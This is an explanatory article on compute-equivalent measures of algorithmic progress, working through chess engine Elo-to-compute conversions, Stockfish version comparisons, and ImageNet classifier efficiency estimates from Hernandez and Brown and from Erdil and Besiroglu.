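# Comparing compute-equivalent estimates of algorithmic progress across chess, vision, language, solvers and protein structure

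## What a compute-equivalent gain is and why fields are compared by it

Broadly, computers get better at a task by using more compute or by using algorithms that get more out of the same compute. Compute is the number of arithmetic operations a system performs. Researchers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP) or, for game-playing programs, in board positions searched. In this literature, "algorithms" means nearly everything other than compute, including the design of a neural network, the rule for pruning a search tree, and the training recipe. It often includes the quality of the training data too, because few studies can separate the effects of data from those of algorithms.

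Training compute goes into building a model once, and run-time compute goes into producing each move, answer or solution afterwards. A traditional chess engine relies almost entirely on run-time compute, whereas a large language model (a neural network that learns to predict text) needs a lot of both.

Researchers have tried to estimate how much of the progress in chess engines, image classifiers, language models, optimization software, protein structure prediction and other fields came from better algorithms and how much came from more compute. Forecasters care because progress that came mostly from compute should slow when chips stop getting cheaper, while progress that came mostly from better algorithms could continue on existing machines.

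### Five metrics and no exchange rate

Each field measures performance differently. Chess engines have Elo ratings, which are calculated from game results, and the gap between two ratings predicts how often the stronger player wins. Vision researchers use accuracy, the percentage of test images that a classifier labels correctly. For language models, the measure is perplexity, the exponential of the average prediction loss per token (a word or part of a word), which falls as the model predicts text better. Solvers are compared by runtime, the time they take to find the best answer to an optimization problem or to determine whether any assignment of values makes a logical formula true. Protein structure predictions are scored by GDT_TS (Global Distance Test total score), which runs from 0 to 100 and rises with the similarity between the predicted structure and the one determined in the laboratory.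 Some recent work on language models also combines results from many tests into one capability scale.

There is no obvious way to compare a gain of 50 Elo points with a gain of 5 percentage points in accuracy. Even on one metric, gains of the same size can represent different amounts of progress. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, point out that going from 94.99% to 99.99% accuracy is much more impressive than going from 89% to 94%. The first gain cuts errors about 500-fold, while the second cuts them by less than half. Whether progress seems to speed up also depends on the metric. Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, gives the example of a chess program whose speed keeps doubling, so that the number of positions it examines grows exponentially while its Elo rating rises linearly.

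Hernandez and Brown borrowed their method from classic computer science, where one sorting method is better than another if it produces the same sorted list in fewer operations. They measured how much training compute a network needed to match the performance of AlexNet, the image classifier that set the standard in 2012. The compute required fell 44-fold in seven years, halving about every 16 months. This interval is called the doubling time of algorithmic progress because halving the compute needed for a fixed result has the same effect as doubling the compute available.

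### The definition

The term "compute-equivalent gain" comes from Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They wanted to compare techniques that improve a language model after its main training, such as teaching it to use a web browser, and that different developers had tested on different benchmarks. Their procedure has four steps:

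1. Train a model with compute C, without the technique, and measure its performance p.
2. Train a model with the same compute C, add the technique, and measure its performance p*.
3. Estimate the compute C′ that a model without the technique would need to reach p*.
4. Divide. The compute-equivalent gain is C′/C.

If the plain model needs five times the compute to match the improved model, the gain is 5. Both training runs must make the best possible use of their compute, or part of the gain would only reflect waste in the baseline. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) defines the same ratio as the compute of a baseline model divided by the compute of a more efficient model that performs equally well.

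Step three is the difficult one, because often nobody has trained the larger model. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and worked from published results. Sometimes these gave a lower bound. On mathematical word problems, a model with 6 billion parameters, helped by a second model that ranked 100 candidate answers, outperformed a model with 175 billion parameters. The larger model had taken about 26 times as much training compute, so the gain exceeds 26. (Generating and ranking all those answers also multiplied the run-time compute by about 200, which the figure of 26 leaves out.)

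In other cases, Davidson and colleagues assumed that scores rise linearly with the logarithm of compute. A 200-fold increase in compute raised a mathematics score by 20 points, and a better way of training the ranking model raised it by 8, so they calculated a compute-equivalent gain of 200^(8/20), or about 8. The same assumption yielded a gain of 1,200,000 for another combination of techniques, also measured on mathematics problems. They thought some of these estimates were implausibly high and took them as a sign that the linear assumption was wrong. Because the improvement in score is in the exponent, a moderate improvement produces an enormous compute-equivalent gain where scores rise slowly with compute.

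A compute-equivalent gain is specific to one benchmark and one family of models. Davidson and colleagues warn that a gain of 5 on one benchmark may be less useful overall than five times the training compute, which tends to improve performance on many tasks.

Effective compute is actual compute multiplied by the compute-equivalent gain from better algorithms. Hernandez and Brown estimated that the largest AI training runs used 300,000 times as much compute in 2018 as in 2012, and that algorithms became 25 times as efficient over those years, which makes a 7.5-million-fold increase in effective compute. They called this estimate more speculative than the rest of their paper. The factor of 25 came from image classification at AlexNet's level, but the largest training runs of 2018 were for other tasks.

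### One shift, two readings

An algorithm's performance can be plotted as a rising curve against compute, with compute on a logarithmic horizontal axis so that each equal step to the right doubles it. A better algorithm's curve lies above and to the left of the old one's. The newsletter of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, describes two ways to measure the distance between the curves. The horizontal distance at a chosen level of performance is the fixed-performance saving, or how much less compute the new algorithm needs. The vertical distance at a chosen amount of compute is the fixed-compute gain, or how much better the new algorithm performs, in the metric's units.

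The log share of algorithms divides credit for progress between algorithms and compute. It is the logarithm of the algorithmic factor divided by the sum of the logarithms of the algorithmic and compute factors. Suppose that over some period better algorithms were worth an 8-fold increase in compute, while actual compute grew 32-fold. Effective compute then grew 256-fold, or by eight doublings. Three of those came from algorithms and five from compute, so the log share of algorithms is 3/8. Because the factors multiply, a share calculated from the raw factors depends on the length of the period. Dividing 8 by the sum of 8 and 32 gives algorithms a fifth of the credit over the whole period, but if both factors grew steadily, the same method gives them a third in each half. The log share is 3/8 in both cases.

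If every doubling of compute adds 10 points to the score under both algorithms, the new algorithm contributes 30 points and the extra compute 50, so the algorithm's share of the improvement is again 3/8. The vertical and horizontal readings agree because the two curves are straight and parallel. If the old algorithm scores a + k·log₂C with compute C and the new one scores g points more at every budget, the compute-equivalent gain is always 2^(g/k).

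The agreement fails when the slopes differ. If the new algorithm gains 12 points per doubling of compute instead of 10, with the same 30-point lead at the old budget, then switching to it and increasing compute 32-fold raises the score by 90 points.

- Measured vertically at the old budget, the algorithm accounts for 30 of the 90 points, or 1/3.
- Measured vertically at the new budget, its lead has widened to 40 points, or 4/9.
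- Measured horizontally at the old budget, the gain is still 8-fold, because the old algorithm would need three doublings to make up 30 points, and the log share is still 3/8.

All three calculations are correct. Analysts can average over such choices with a Shapley share or answer a different question with a variance share, but they still have to make a choice.

Real curves differ in slope. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small language models of two designs, the older LSTM and the now-dominant Transformer. Epoch AI reads their results as a 6.3-fold gain for the Transformer at 10¹⁵ FLOP and a 26-fold gain at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. Because such an improvement is scale-dependent, Gundlach and colleagues define the gain as a function f(C), where the new algorithm with compute C/f(C) matches the old one with compute C. Any published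 multiplier is one point on that function. The function has no value where the old algorithm levels off below the score in question, because no amount of compute would let it reach that score.

Many estimates nevertheless assume parallel lines, partly for lack of data. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) attributes all algorithmic progress to a shift of the line and leaves changes in slope to future work, since measuring them would require frontier models trained at very different scales. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares the standard calculation to the Solow residual, the part of economic growth that measured inputs leave unexplained. The calculation counts any growth in capability that compute does not explain as algorithmic progress. The paper also sketches an extreme alternative in which better algorithms help only while compute keeps pace with them.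 A residual measured over years of fast compute growth would then be a poor guide to how much new algorithms could improve capability with fixed compute.

### Three headline numbers

Grace's report, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is an early attempt to compare several fields. It covers solvers for logical satisfiability (SAT) problems, chess and Go programs, physics simulations, the factoring of large numbers, mixed integer programming (optimization in which some quantities must be whole numbers) and some forms of machine learning. Grace found that in many of these areas, gains from algorithms had been roughly 50 to 100% as large as gains from hardware. If the two add up as in the example above, algorithms would account for between a third and a half of the total gain.

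That range depends on a good deal of judgment. MIRI's announcement, also titled *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, defines algorithmic progress as better performance for a fixed amount of hardware, which is the vertical reading, but few direct comparisons of that kind were available for chess and Go. According to Hernandez and Brown, Grace took published estimates of how many Elo points a doubling of hardware adds, used Moore's law (the doubling of transistors on a chip about every two years) to work out the gain from hardware, and credited software with the rest. Grace called the chess estimates very noisy and could not tell how much of the progress in factoring came from hardware.

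Selection bias was also a concern, because people notice problems that are improving quickly. The physics simulations and the mixed integer programs had both drawn attention because of their speedups. Grace advised treating many of the estimates as optimistic rather than representative, and trusting competitions over retrospective surveys.

*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) compares fields by how fast their algorithms improve. One chart plots estimated doubling times from across computer science alongside a two-year line for Moore's law. The paper concludes that algorithms often double effective compute every one to two years, though progress stagnates in some fields and is much faster in others. The studies reviewed measure progress in different ways. Work on optimization solvers compares the runtimes of old and new software, work on image classifiers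 compares training compute, and Dorner's 2021 study of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, counts the trials. For some problems the chart gives several doubling times, depending on the size of the input.

Calculating the algorithmic share of progress from a doubling time also requires the growth rate of compute. If algorithms double effective compute every 12 months and actual compute doubles every 6, the log share of algorithms is 1/3. If compute doubles only every 24 months, the same algorithmic progress has a share of 2/3. A field can therefore have fast algorithmic progress but a low algorithmic share if heavy spending on machines makes its compute grow even faster.

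*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) reports the figures that seem most favourable to compute. For chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil exploration, it fits a line relating performance to the logarithm of computing power, and it reports that computing power "explains" 49 to 94% of the variation in performance. "Explains" has its statistical sense here, so the percentages measure how closely the points follow the line. If algorithms and compute improved in lockstep, compute would explain 100% of the variation even if algorithms had caused half the improvement. Thompson and colleagues allow for this in weather prediction, where they credit the improvement to computing power together with the algorithms needed to use it.

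The two kinds of estimate conflict for chess. Thompson and colleagues attribute 12% of the variation to everything other than computing power, including algorithmic improvements independent of it, while Grace judged the evidence consistent with hardware accounting for only about half of all progress. Hardware and search algorithms improved over the same decades, so a regression on compute alone attributes some of the algorithmic gains to compute. Grace subtracts hardware's contribution from total progress, so any error in the assumed gain from a hardware doubling becomes an error in the software estimate.

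## Chess engines: turning Elo ratings into compute

Chess is easy to experiment on because old engines still run on modern computers. Anyone can give an old engine more time and find out how much it needs to match a new one. A chess engine searches through possible sequences of moves, scores each position it reaches, and plays the move that leads to the best position it can force. Each position searched is a node, and testers usually measure compute in nodes per move. On the same machine, an engine with twice the time searches about twice as many nodes, so testers often vary the time instead.

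### What a rating gap means

In the Elo system, a win counts as one point and a draw as half a point. A player rated x points above the opponent has an expected score per game of

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−x/400))

Players with equal Elo ratings each have an expected score of 0.5 per game. Regan, in *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*, puts the expected score for a player with a 200-point lead at just under 0.76. Testers play a long match between two engines and use the Elo formula to calculate the rating gap from the score.

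The Elo formula uses only differences between ratings, so the scale has no natural zero. Whoever compiles a rating list has to fix the rating of at least one player, and a rating of 3500 on one list may not mean the same as 3500 on another.

Even the Elo gap between two engines depends on how many of their games are drawn. The developers of Stockfish, an open-source engine that has won the main computer chess events for years, give the example of a match that one engine wins with 19 wins, 79 draws and 2 losses. The winner is clearly stronger, but its score of 58.5 out of 100 corresponds to a gap of only about 60 Elo. If the draws were left out, the same wins and losses would give a gap of about 390 Elo.

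Top engines draw nearly all their games from balanced openings, so testers often start from positions that favour one side and let each engine play both sides. The choice of openings can greatly change the measured Elo gap between engines. In *Useful data*, a collection of test results from the Stockfish project's wiki, Stockfish 17 leads Stockfish 14 by 164 Elo with unbalanced openings and by 72 with balanced ones. Each engine had one minute per game plus 0.6 seconds per move in both tests. Computer Chess Index (2026), a rating list that uses balanced openings, lists a gap of 61 Elo between the two versions at the same speed.

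Matches between versions of the same engine also tend to exaggerate progress. Stockfish 13 is 631 Elo stronger than Stockfish 3 in the project's own tests but only 379 stronger on a public list that includes many other engines. This is probably because the two versions share most of their chess knowledge. The stronger version detects nearly everything the weaker one does and a little more, so it wins steadily, whereas unrelated engines differ in many other ways. Regan quotes a 1990 study by Hans Berliner and colleagues, who ran many self-play experiments and warned that projections based on self-play had repeatedly overestimated the actual gain.

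The pattern continues in recent releases. The developers report that Stockfish 18, from January 2026, gained up to 46 Elo over version 17. Computer Chess Index puts the gain at 10 to 31, depending on the speed of the games. (They report up to 44 more for Stockfish 19, which came out later in the year.)

### How much Elo a doubling of compute buys

A rating gap of g Elo points converts to a compute factor of 2^(g/k), where the exchange rate k is the number of Elo points an engine gains when its compute doubles. The conversion is not simple, because k varies.

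In *Scaling at 2x nodes (or doubling time control)*, Laskos measured k for Houdini 3, a leading engine of the early 2010s. Houdini played matches against a copy of itself that searched half as many nodes, starting at very low node counts and moving to higher ones. Each match had about 5,000 games at the lowest node counts and 1,000 at the highest. The last column below converts a 100-Elo improvement into compute at each node count.

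| Nodes per move | Elo gained | Games drawn | Compute worth 100 Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 → 4,000 | 303 | 16% | 1.3× |
| 16,000 → 32,000 | 208 | 27% | 1.4× |
| 128,000 → 256,000 | 136 | 43% | 1.7× |
| 1 million → 2 million | 93 | 57% | 2.1× |
| 2 million → 4 million | 79 | 61% | 2.4× |
| 4 million → 8 million | 78 | 64% | 2.4× |

The number of positions grows exponentially with search depth, so each doubling of compute adds roughly the same depth. The extra depth helps an engine less if it already searches far ahead.

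Hippke (2021), in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, found a much steeper decline with Stockfish 8, an engine from 2016. Hippke started from the engine's published rating of 3302 on an old Athlon processor, at an average of 22.5 seconds, or about 17.5 million nodes, per move. Hippke then played the engine against a copy with half the time, that copy against one with a quarter of the time, and so on for twelve halvings. The first halving lowered the rating by only 14 Elo, while the last lowered it by 335. At 14 Elo per doubling, a 100-Elo improvement is equivalent to more than seven doublings, or about 140 times the compute.

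The figure of 140 is uncertain because Hippke played only 100 games at the top level. Even if four-fifths of them were draws, the standard error would be about 16 Elo, which is larger than the measured gain. If the true gain were 30 Elo, the factor would be 10 instead of 140. The results at lower levels are noisy too. Successive halvings lowered the rating by 108, 67, 53, 175 and 86 Elo, though the real curve is presumably smooth.

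*Useful data* includes an older test that disagrees with Hippke's curve. In 1,000 games, Stockfish gained 218 ± 16 Elo from eight times as much time, or 73 Elo per doubling. If the engine searched about a million nodes per second, those games cover roughly the same range as Hippke's top three doublings, which add only 62 Elo in total. A 100-Elo improvement in this range is therefore worth 2.6 times the compute according to the older test, but about 29 times according to Hippke's curve.

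Some of the decline is an artefact of draws. In the forum thread *How many Elo points change for a doubling of uP time?*, Adam Hair reports that the gain per doubling falls much less when the calculation excludes draws. Laskos's results support this. If only wins and losses counted, the gain would fall from 416 Elo for the first doubling to 247 for the twelfth, a drop of about 40% instead of nearly 75%.

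Self-play doesn't fully explain this either. In *Elo points gain from doubling time*, Laskos tested another engine, Komodo 5, against Houdini 3 instead of against itself. Doubling Komodo's time three times, from half a second per move to four seconds, added 107, then 93, then 81 Elo.

Eventually k must fall to zero, because no engine can do better than perfect play. Regan argues for such a ceiling on ratings. If a strong engine could draw one game in ten against any opponent, its expected score would never fall below 0.05, so by the Elo formula no opponent could rate more than about 510 points above it. Nobody knows how close the ceiling is. Laskos extrapolated the Houdini curve to infinite time and put perfect play at about 4870, some 1,700 points above Houdini's rating. Another forum member used Laskos's rule of thumb and got less than 4600.

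### An old engine on a newer computer

Rating lists show how fast computer chess has improved, but they often combine the effects of better programs and better machines. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* describes an unusual jump in the Swedish Chess Computer Association's ratings in 2008. The association had moved some programs to a faster computer just as a much stronger engine, Deep Rybka 3, took the lead. Thompson and colleagues also have difficulty separating the two effects when they regress Elo on compute.

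An experiment can separate the effects of software and hardware. For *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021), Hippke first played Rebel 6.0, an engine from the 1990s, against a current Stockfish on a modern computer. Rebel lost all 1,000 games. Because this result gives only a lower limit on the gap in strength, Hippke switched to two versions of Stockfish that were closer in strength, version 3 from 2013 and version 13 from 2021.

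A good home processor searched about 10 million nodes per second in 2013 and 78 million in 2021, so hardware had become roughly 8 times as fast. Hippke varied the time that each engine had and looked for two numbers:

- Stockfish 3 needed 32 times as much compute to match Stockfish 13, with a stated uncertainty of 30 to 35.
- With 8 times as much compute, Stockfish 3 gained 189 Elo. That closes 50% of the rating-list gap of 379, or 30% of the self-play gap of 631.

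Algorithms contributed five doublings and hardware three, so algorithms account for 5/8, or about 62%, of the total gain on a log scale. Algorithms halved the compute needed about every 19 months.

The answer is less clear in Elo. Hippke concluded that compute explains 30 to 50% of the progress and algorithms 50 to 70%, but this treats the gap between the two engines as the total progress. The gap compares the engines on equal hardware, so all of it comes from the newer program, and the 189 Elo from the faster computer has to be added. If the gap is about the same on old and new hardware, total progress is 568 Elo with the rating-list figure and 820 with the self-play figure.

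| What the share divides | Calculation | Algorithmic share |
|---|---|---|
| Doublings of compute | 5 / (5 + 3) | 62% |
| Rating-list gap | (379 − 189) / 379 | 50% |
| Self-play gap | (631 − 189) / 631 | 70% |
| Rating-list gap plus hardware gain | 379 / (379 + 189) | 67% |
| Self-play gap plus hardware gain | 631 / (631 + 189) | 77% |

None of the Elo shares is reliable, because the figures behind them are inconsistent. The first three doublings of compute gave Stockfish 3 a total of 189 Elo, or 63 each. Two more doublings brought it level with Stockfish 13, so they must have closed the remaining gap, which is 190 Elo (95 per doubling) on the rating list's scale and 442 Elo (221 per doubling) on the self-play scale. On either scale, the later doublings would have added more Elo than the earlier ones, whereas Laskos and Hippke both measured gains that shrink as compute increases.

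The likely explanation is that Hippke's 189 Elo are not on the same scale as either gap. If returns to compute are constant or falling, the first three of five doublings must close at least three-fifths of the gap. The gap would then be at most 189 × 5/3 = 315 Elo on the scale of Hippke's matches, and the algorithmic share would be at most 315/(315 + 189), which is again 5/8.

The factor of 32 avoids this problem. Two engines that score 50% against each other have equal ratings on any Elo scale, so finding the point where they are equal doesn't require converting Elo into compute.

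Hippke also tested only fast games, of 30 seconds or less, and assumed that longer games would give similar results. The number of games was small too. Hippke considered 100 the minimum for a useful result, but a 100-game match with half the games drawn has a standard error of about 25 Elo. At 63 to 95 Elo per doubling, this alone makes the compute factor uncertain by 20 to 30% in each direction, so the range of 30 to 35 looks too narrow unless it combines several matches. The test also leaves out the compute used to train the small neural network that Stockfish 13 uses to evaluate positions.

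### The same lead at two speeds

A newer and much larger test shows that longer games can change the answer. *Useful data* compares Stockfish 14, from July 2021, with Stockfish 17, from September 2024, in matches of more than 70,000 games each. Each engine starts with 10 seconds on the clock in the short games and 60 seconds in the long ones. The testers then give Stockfish 14 increasing amounts of extra time. With unbalanced openings, Stockfish 17's lead in Elo changes as follows.

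| Time for Stockfish 14 | Lead in short games | Lead in long games |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 165 | 164 |
| 4× | 42 | 88 |
| 6× | 7 | 63 |
| 8× | −18 | 46 |

With equal time, Stockfish 17's lead over Stockfish 14 is practically the same in short and long games. The fixed-compute gain alone therefore doesn't show that speed affects how much extra time Stockfish 14 needs to catch up. It needs about 6 times as much time in the short games and, according to the project, 16 times as much in the long ones. The published results stop at 8 times, with Stockfish 17 still ahead, so 16 appears to be an extrapolation. The factor is larger in long games because extra time helps Stockfish 14 less there. Over the first two doublings, it gains about 62 Elo per doubling in the short games and 38 in the long ones.

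According to the Stockfish 17 announcement, which uses the lower figure, users upgrading from Stockfish 14 can analyse games at least 6 times faster at roughly the same quality. Over the 38 months between the two releases, a factor of 6 means that algorithms halved the compute needed about every 15 months, while a factor of 16 means they halved it every 9.5 months.

With balanced openings, the two measures move in opposite directions as games get longer. The new engine's lead at equal time shrinks from 108 Elo in the short games to 72 in the long ones, but the time the old engine needs to match it rises from 4 to 6 times as much in the short games to more than 8 times as much in the long ones.

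The same data show that taking the Elo gap and the exchange rate from different tests can give the wrong compute factor. Dividing the 72 Elo gap from balanced openings by the 38 Elo per doubling from unbalanced ones gives 1.9 doublings, or a factor of 3.7. This is too low, because Stockfish 14 is still behind with 8 times the compute.

Computer Chess Index has ratings for every major version of Stockfish from 2016 to early 2026 on the same processor. Stockfish 18 leads Stockfish 8 by 521 Elo in games of about 8 seconds per engine, by 348 in one-minute games and by 356 at the slowest speed. The gain at fixed compute again depends on the amount of compute. These ratings do not show how much extra time Stockfish 8 would need to match Stockfish 18.

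The compute-equivalent gain from a single algorithmic change can also depend on how much compute the engine uses. *Stockfish and Lc0, test at different number of nodes* describes more than 110,000 games, most of them at low node counts, including a comparison of Stockfish 13 with its neural network switched on and off. Below about 800 nodes per move, the network brought no benefit, and the older evaluation was sometimes better. At high node counts, the engine with the network needed only a sixteenth of the nodes to match the engine without it. At 64 million nodes, the network gave a lead of about 100 Elo. The compute-equivalent gain, counted in nodes, therefore rises from 1 or less to 16. The older evaluation is about twice as fast, which cuts the gain to about 8 when both engines have equal time.

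### Progress seen from 1995 and from 2015

The AI researcher Paul Christiano (2021), in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, proposed an experiment to deal with this dependence on scale. Christiano wanted to separate three sources of progress: better software, bigger computers, and software that is better adapted to bigger computers. The design has two matches:

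1. Run an old engine on the hardware of its day and find out how little compute a new engine needs to beat it.
2. Run the new engine on the hardware of its own day and find out how much compute the old engine needs to beat it.

The first match measures progress on the problem the old engine's programmers were trying to solve. It may understate what programmers could have achieved, because few still try to write the best chess engine for a very slow computer. The second match also includes the gains from adapting engines to modern machines. Christiano expected common estimates of software progress to fall between the two results.

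Christiano used Hippke's data on Stockfish 8 to make a rough version of this comparison. The old engine was Fritz, which won the World Computer Chess Championship in 1995, and the new one was Stockfish 8, which evaluates positions without a neural network. With modern algorithms, a team could have won in 1995 for about one-fiftieth of what the winner spent on compute. With modern hardware and the old algorithms, it could have won for far less than a thousandth. If hardware reduced the spending needed by at least a factor of 1,000, algorithms account for at most 36% of the combined improvement on a log scale.

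At the 2015 level of play, the order reverses. The old engine does not reach that level on modern hardware, or with any practical amount of extra compute. The compute-equivalent gain of the new algorithms is still finite, because in principle an engine that searched every line to the end would play perfectly, but it is so large that the log share of algorithms approaches 100%. Both answers describe the same two curves over the same twenty years and differ only in the reference level.

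The hardware factor needs care because Christiano counted money spent on compute rather than operations. The ratio also depends on which old champion is used. Christiano expected it to be far more extreme for Deep Blue, the IBM supercomputer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. According to Hippke, Stockfish 8 could have played at about Kasparov's level on an ordinary 1997 home computer.

A simple model suggested by one reader of Christiano's comparison explains the reversal. From the shape of the curves, the reader proposed that Elo rises with the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, and that better software adds a constant number of points per year. If compute grows exponentially at a constant rate, it adds fewer points each year, while software adds the same number. Compute therefore accounts for most of the early progress and software for most of the later progress, without a change in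 the pace of either.

In this model a fixed gain in Elo is worth raising compute to a fixed power. Suppose the old engine needs C^1.5 nodes to match the new one at C nodes. Then:

- at 10,000 nodes, the old engine needs a million, and the compute-equivalent gain is 100;
- at a million nodes, it needs a billion, and the gain is 1,000;
- at 100 million nodes, it needs a trillion, and the gain is 10,000.

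The new engine's lead in Elo is the same in all three cases. The model probably understates how quickly the gain from each doubling shrinks, at least for Houdini. By Laskos's rule of thumb, a doubling at N nodes adds about 18,100/(ln N)² Elo, which shrinks faster than the gain under the double logarithm.

Direct matches between old and new engines also suggest large gains at high levels of play. Regan mentions a 2014 match in which a then-current engine on a smartphone easily beat a ten-year-old engine on hardware 50 times as fast, so the compute-equivalent gain at that level was more than 50. In November 2025, a chess enthusiast gave Stockfish 1.9.1, from 2011, two hours for a game in which Stockfish 17.1 had one minute, and the old engine lost despite having 120 times as much time. The two engines are 496 Elo apart on a public rating list. To make up that difference, the old engine should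 need 18 times as much time at 120 Elo per doubling, or 256 times as much at 62 Elo per doubling. The usual conversion therefore would not have predicted the result with any confidence, although one game is weak evidence.

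## Image classifiers: accuracy and the effect of a ceiling

Image classifiers are close enough to the top of their accuracy scale for the ceiling to affect estimates of algorithmic progress, whereas nobody knows how close chess engines are to perfect play. Most estimates for image classifiers use ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, with about 1.28 million for training and a validation set of 50,000 for testing. Top-1 accuracy is the percentage of test images for which the classifier's first guess matches the label. Top-5 accuracy also accepts a match among its first five guesses.

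### Retraining newer networks to AlexNet's level

Hernandez and Brown trained AlexNet and 14 newer networks, mostly from public code, and got figures for EfficientNet-b0 from its developers. They calculated the compute each network needed to match AlexNet's top-5 accuracy of 79.1% by multiplying its passes through the training images by its operations per image. AlexNet took 90 passes at 0.77 billion operations per image. EfficientNet-b0, from 2019, took 4 passes at 0.39 billion. Their 44-fold saving is the ratio of the two, (90 × 0.77) / (4 × 0.39), or about 44.

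Some newer networks needed more compute than older ones. VGG-11, from 2014, needed 1.4 times as much as AlexNet. The 16-month halving time describes whichever network available at each date needed the least compute.

The result depends on training details. AlexNet had reached 78.8% after 62 of its 90 passes, so the last 0.3 points took almost a third of its compute. If its developers had stopped then, the saving would have been 30-fold. Hernandez and Brown also smoothed the schedule that controls how fast the newer networks learn, which often increased the measured saving by a factor of 2 to 4.

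Hernandez and Brown still considered their 44-fold estimate of the efficiency gain too low. Developers had tuned the newer networks for their final accuracy, and only AlexNet had been tuned for AlexNet's level of accuracy. The copy of AlexNet used in the comparison also probably started from better initial settings than the original. The comparison also leaves out any progress AlexNet itself made over earlier classifiers.

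As a check, Hernandez and Brown tried a higher target, the 92.9% top-5 accuracy of ResNet-50, a network from 2015. They reported a tenfold reduction in compute and a halving time of 17 months, which they found surprisingly close to the 16 months at AlexNet's level. But the efficiency records that OpenAI, their employer, published alongside the paper list 17 units of compute for ResNet-50 and 0.75 for the later network, a 23-fold reduction. With the dates in those records, the halving time would be about 12 months.

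### One formula for 124 classifiers

In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) used published results instead of retraining networks. They collected the top-1 accuracy of 124 classifiers, estimated the training compute of each, and fitted a single formula to all of them. They excluded re-implementations because they found the reported results unreliable. They also excluded networks designed by automated search, which would rule out EfficientNet.

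The formula multiplies two terms, one for compute and one for data:

P = σ(C) × σ(D), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

C = 0.889 + 0.159t + 0.154 ln(compute)

D = 1.783 + 0.019t + 0.063 ln(data)

P is the predicted accuracy as a fraction, and t is the number of years since 2012. Compute and data are multiples of what AlexNet used, which Erdil and Besiroglu put at 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP and 1.28 million images. The logistic function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Because the terms multiply, a classifier with too little data or too little compute stays inaccurate however much it has of the other.

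For AlexNet itself, t and both logarithms are zero, so the predicted accuracy is σ(0.889) × σ(1.783) = 0.709 × 0.856, or about 0.61. Erdil and Besiroglu's appendix gives the actual figure as around 0.63. (Their main text gives 36.7%, which must be the error rate.)

Each year of algorithmic progress adds 0.159 to C, while doubling the compute adds 0.154 × ln 2, or 0.107. A year of progress is therefore equivalent to about one and a half doublings of compute, which makes the doubling time 8.1 months. Erdil and Besiroglu also refitted the formula to many random resamples of their data. The average doubling time was 8.95 months, which they rounded to their headline figure of nine months (95% confidence interval of 4 to 25 months).

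### How a ceiling inflates the multiplier

More compute can raise σ(C) towards 1 but no further, so accuracy can never exceed σ(D). With AlexNet's data, this ceiling is 0.856 in 2012. By 2022, ten years of slightly better use of data have raised it to 0.878. An accuracy of 0.85 is just below the old ceiling and further below the new one, which makes a large difference to the compute required:

1. Divide the target by the ceiling to find how large σ(C) must be. The result is 0.993 in 2012 and 0.968 in 2022.
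2. Convert these into values of C with the inverse of the logistic function, ln(p/(1 − p)). The required C is 4.94 in 2012 and 3.42 in 2022.
3. Subtract what the constant and the years of progress already supply, which is 0.889 in 2012 and 2.479 in 2022. Extra compute has to supply the remaining 4.05 in 2012 and 0.94 in 2022.
4. Divide by 0.154 and take the exponential. The classifier needs 270 billion times AlexNet's compute in 2012 and about 440 times in 2022.

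The saving is about 620 million-fold, or 29 halvings in ten years. The same calculation at other thresholds gives the following results.

| Top-1 accuracy | Compute needed in 2012 (AlexNet = 1) | Compute needed in 2022 | Recomputed halving time (months) | Published halving time (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.000015 | 7.7 | 7.72 |
| 0.70 | 53 | 0.00074 | 7.4 | 7.46 |
| 0.80 | 97,000 | 0.38 | 6.7 | 6.71 |
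| 0.84 | 450 million | 56 | 5.2 | 5.35 |
| 0.85 | 270 billion | 440 | 4.1 | – |
| 0.88 | out of reach | out of reach | undefined | 0.67 |

The recomputed halving times are close to the published ones for accuracies up to 0.84. They differ at 0.88, where the compute required in 2012 is infinite and, with the published parameters, the target is also just out of reach in 2022. Erdil and Besiroglu's appendix doesn't give the years or the amount of data behind its figure of 0.67 months. If the compute needed halved every 0.67 months for ten years, it would fall by a factor of about 10⁵⁴. They use the table to argue that threshold-based estimates can vary about tenfold, but most of this range comes from the last row.

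The ceiling inflates the multiplier only if it rises. Over the ten years, the compute term contributes 14.9 halvings at every threshold. The higher ceiling adds another 0.8 at a threshold of 0.60 and 14.3 at 0.85. If the ceiling had stayed at 0.856, the halving time would be 8.1 months at every threshold below it. The rise comes entirely from the yearly gain of 0.019 in the data term, which Erdil and Besiroglu could not distinguish from zero. Their general point holds, because an old design may never reach a new level of accuracy, but their data do not show how strong the effect was on ImageNet.

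A fixed ceiling can still complicate the conversion of accuracy points into compute. By the formula for 2012, doubling compute adds 1.9 points of accuracy at AlexNet's level but only 0.6 points at an accuracy of 0.80. The gain per doubling keeps shrinking as accuracy approaches the ceiling, so another 5 points take about 7 times the compute at AlexNet's level but almost 3 million times at 0.80. In chess, the rating gain per doubling also shrinks as ratings rise.

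The ceiling also depends on how much training data the comparison allows. With 3 billion images instead of AlexNet's 1.28 million, the formula gives a 2012 ceiling of 0.907, and the halving time at 0.88 becomes 6.3 months. The infinite saving in the table therefore applies only to a classifier limited to ImageNet's own training images.

### Nine months or sixteen

Erdil and Besiroglu's table doesn't support their suggestion that Hernandez and Brown got a longer halving time partly because AlexNet's accuracy is such a low threshold. At 0.60, close to AlexNet's accuracy, the table gives a halving time of 7.7 months, about half of Hernandez and Brown's 16. From 2012 to 2019, the formula implies a roughly 2,000-fold reduction in compute at this threshold, whereas Hernandez and Brown measured a 44-fold reduction.

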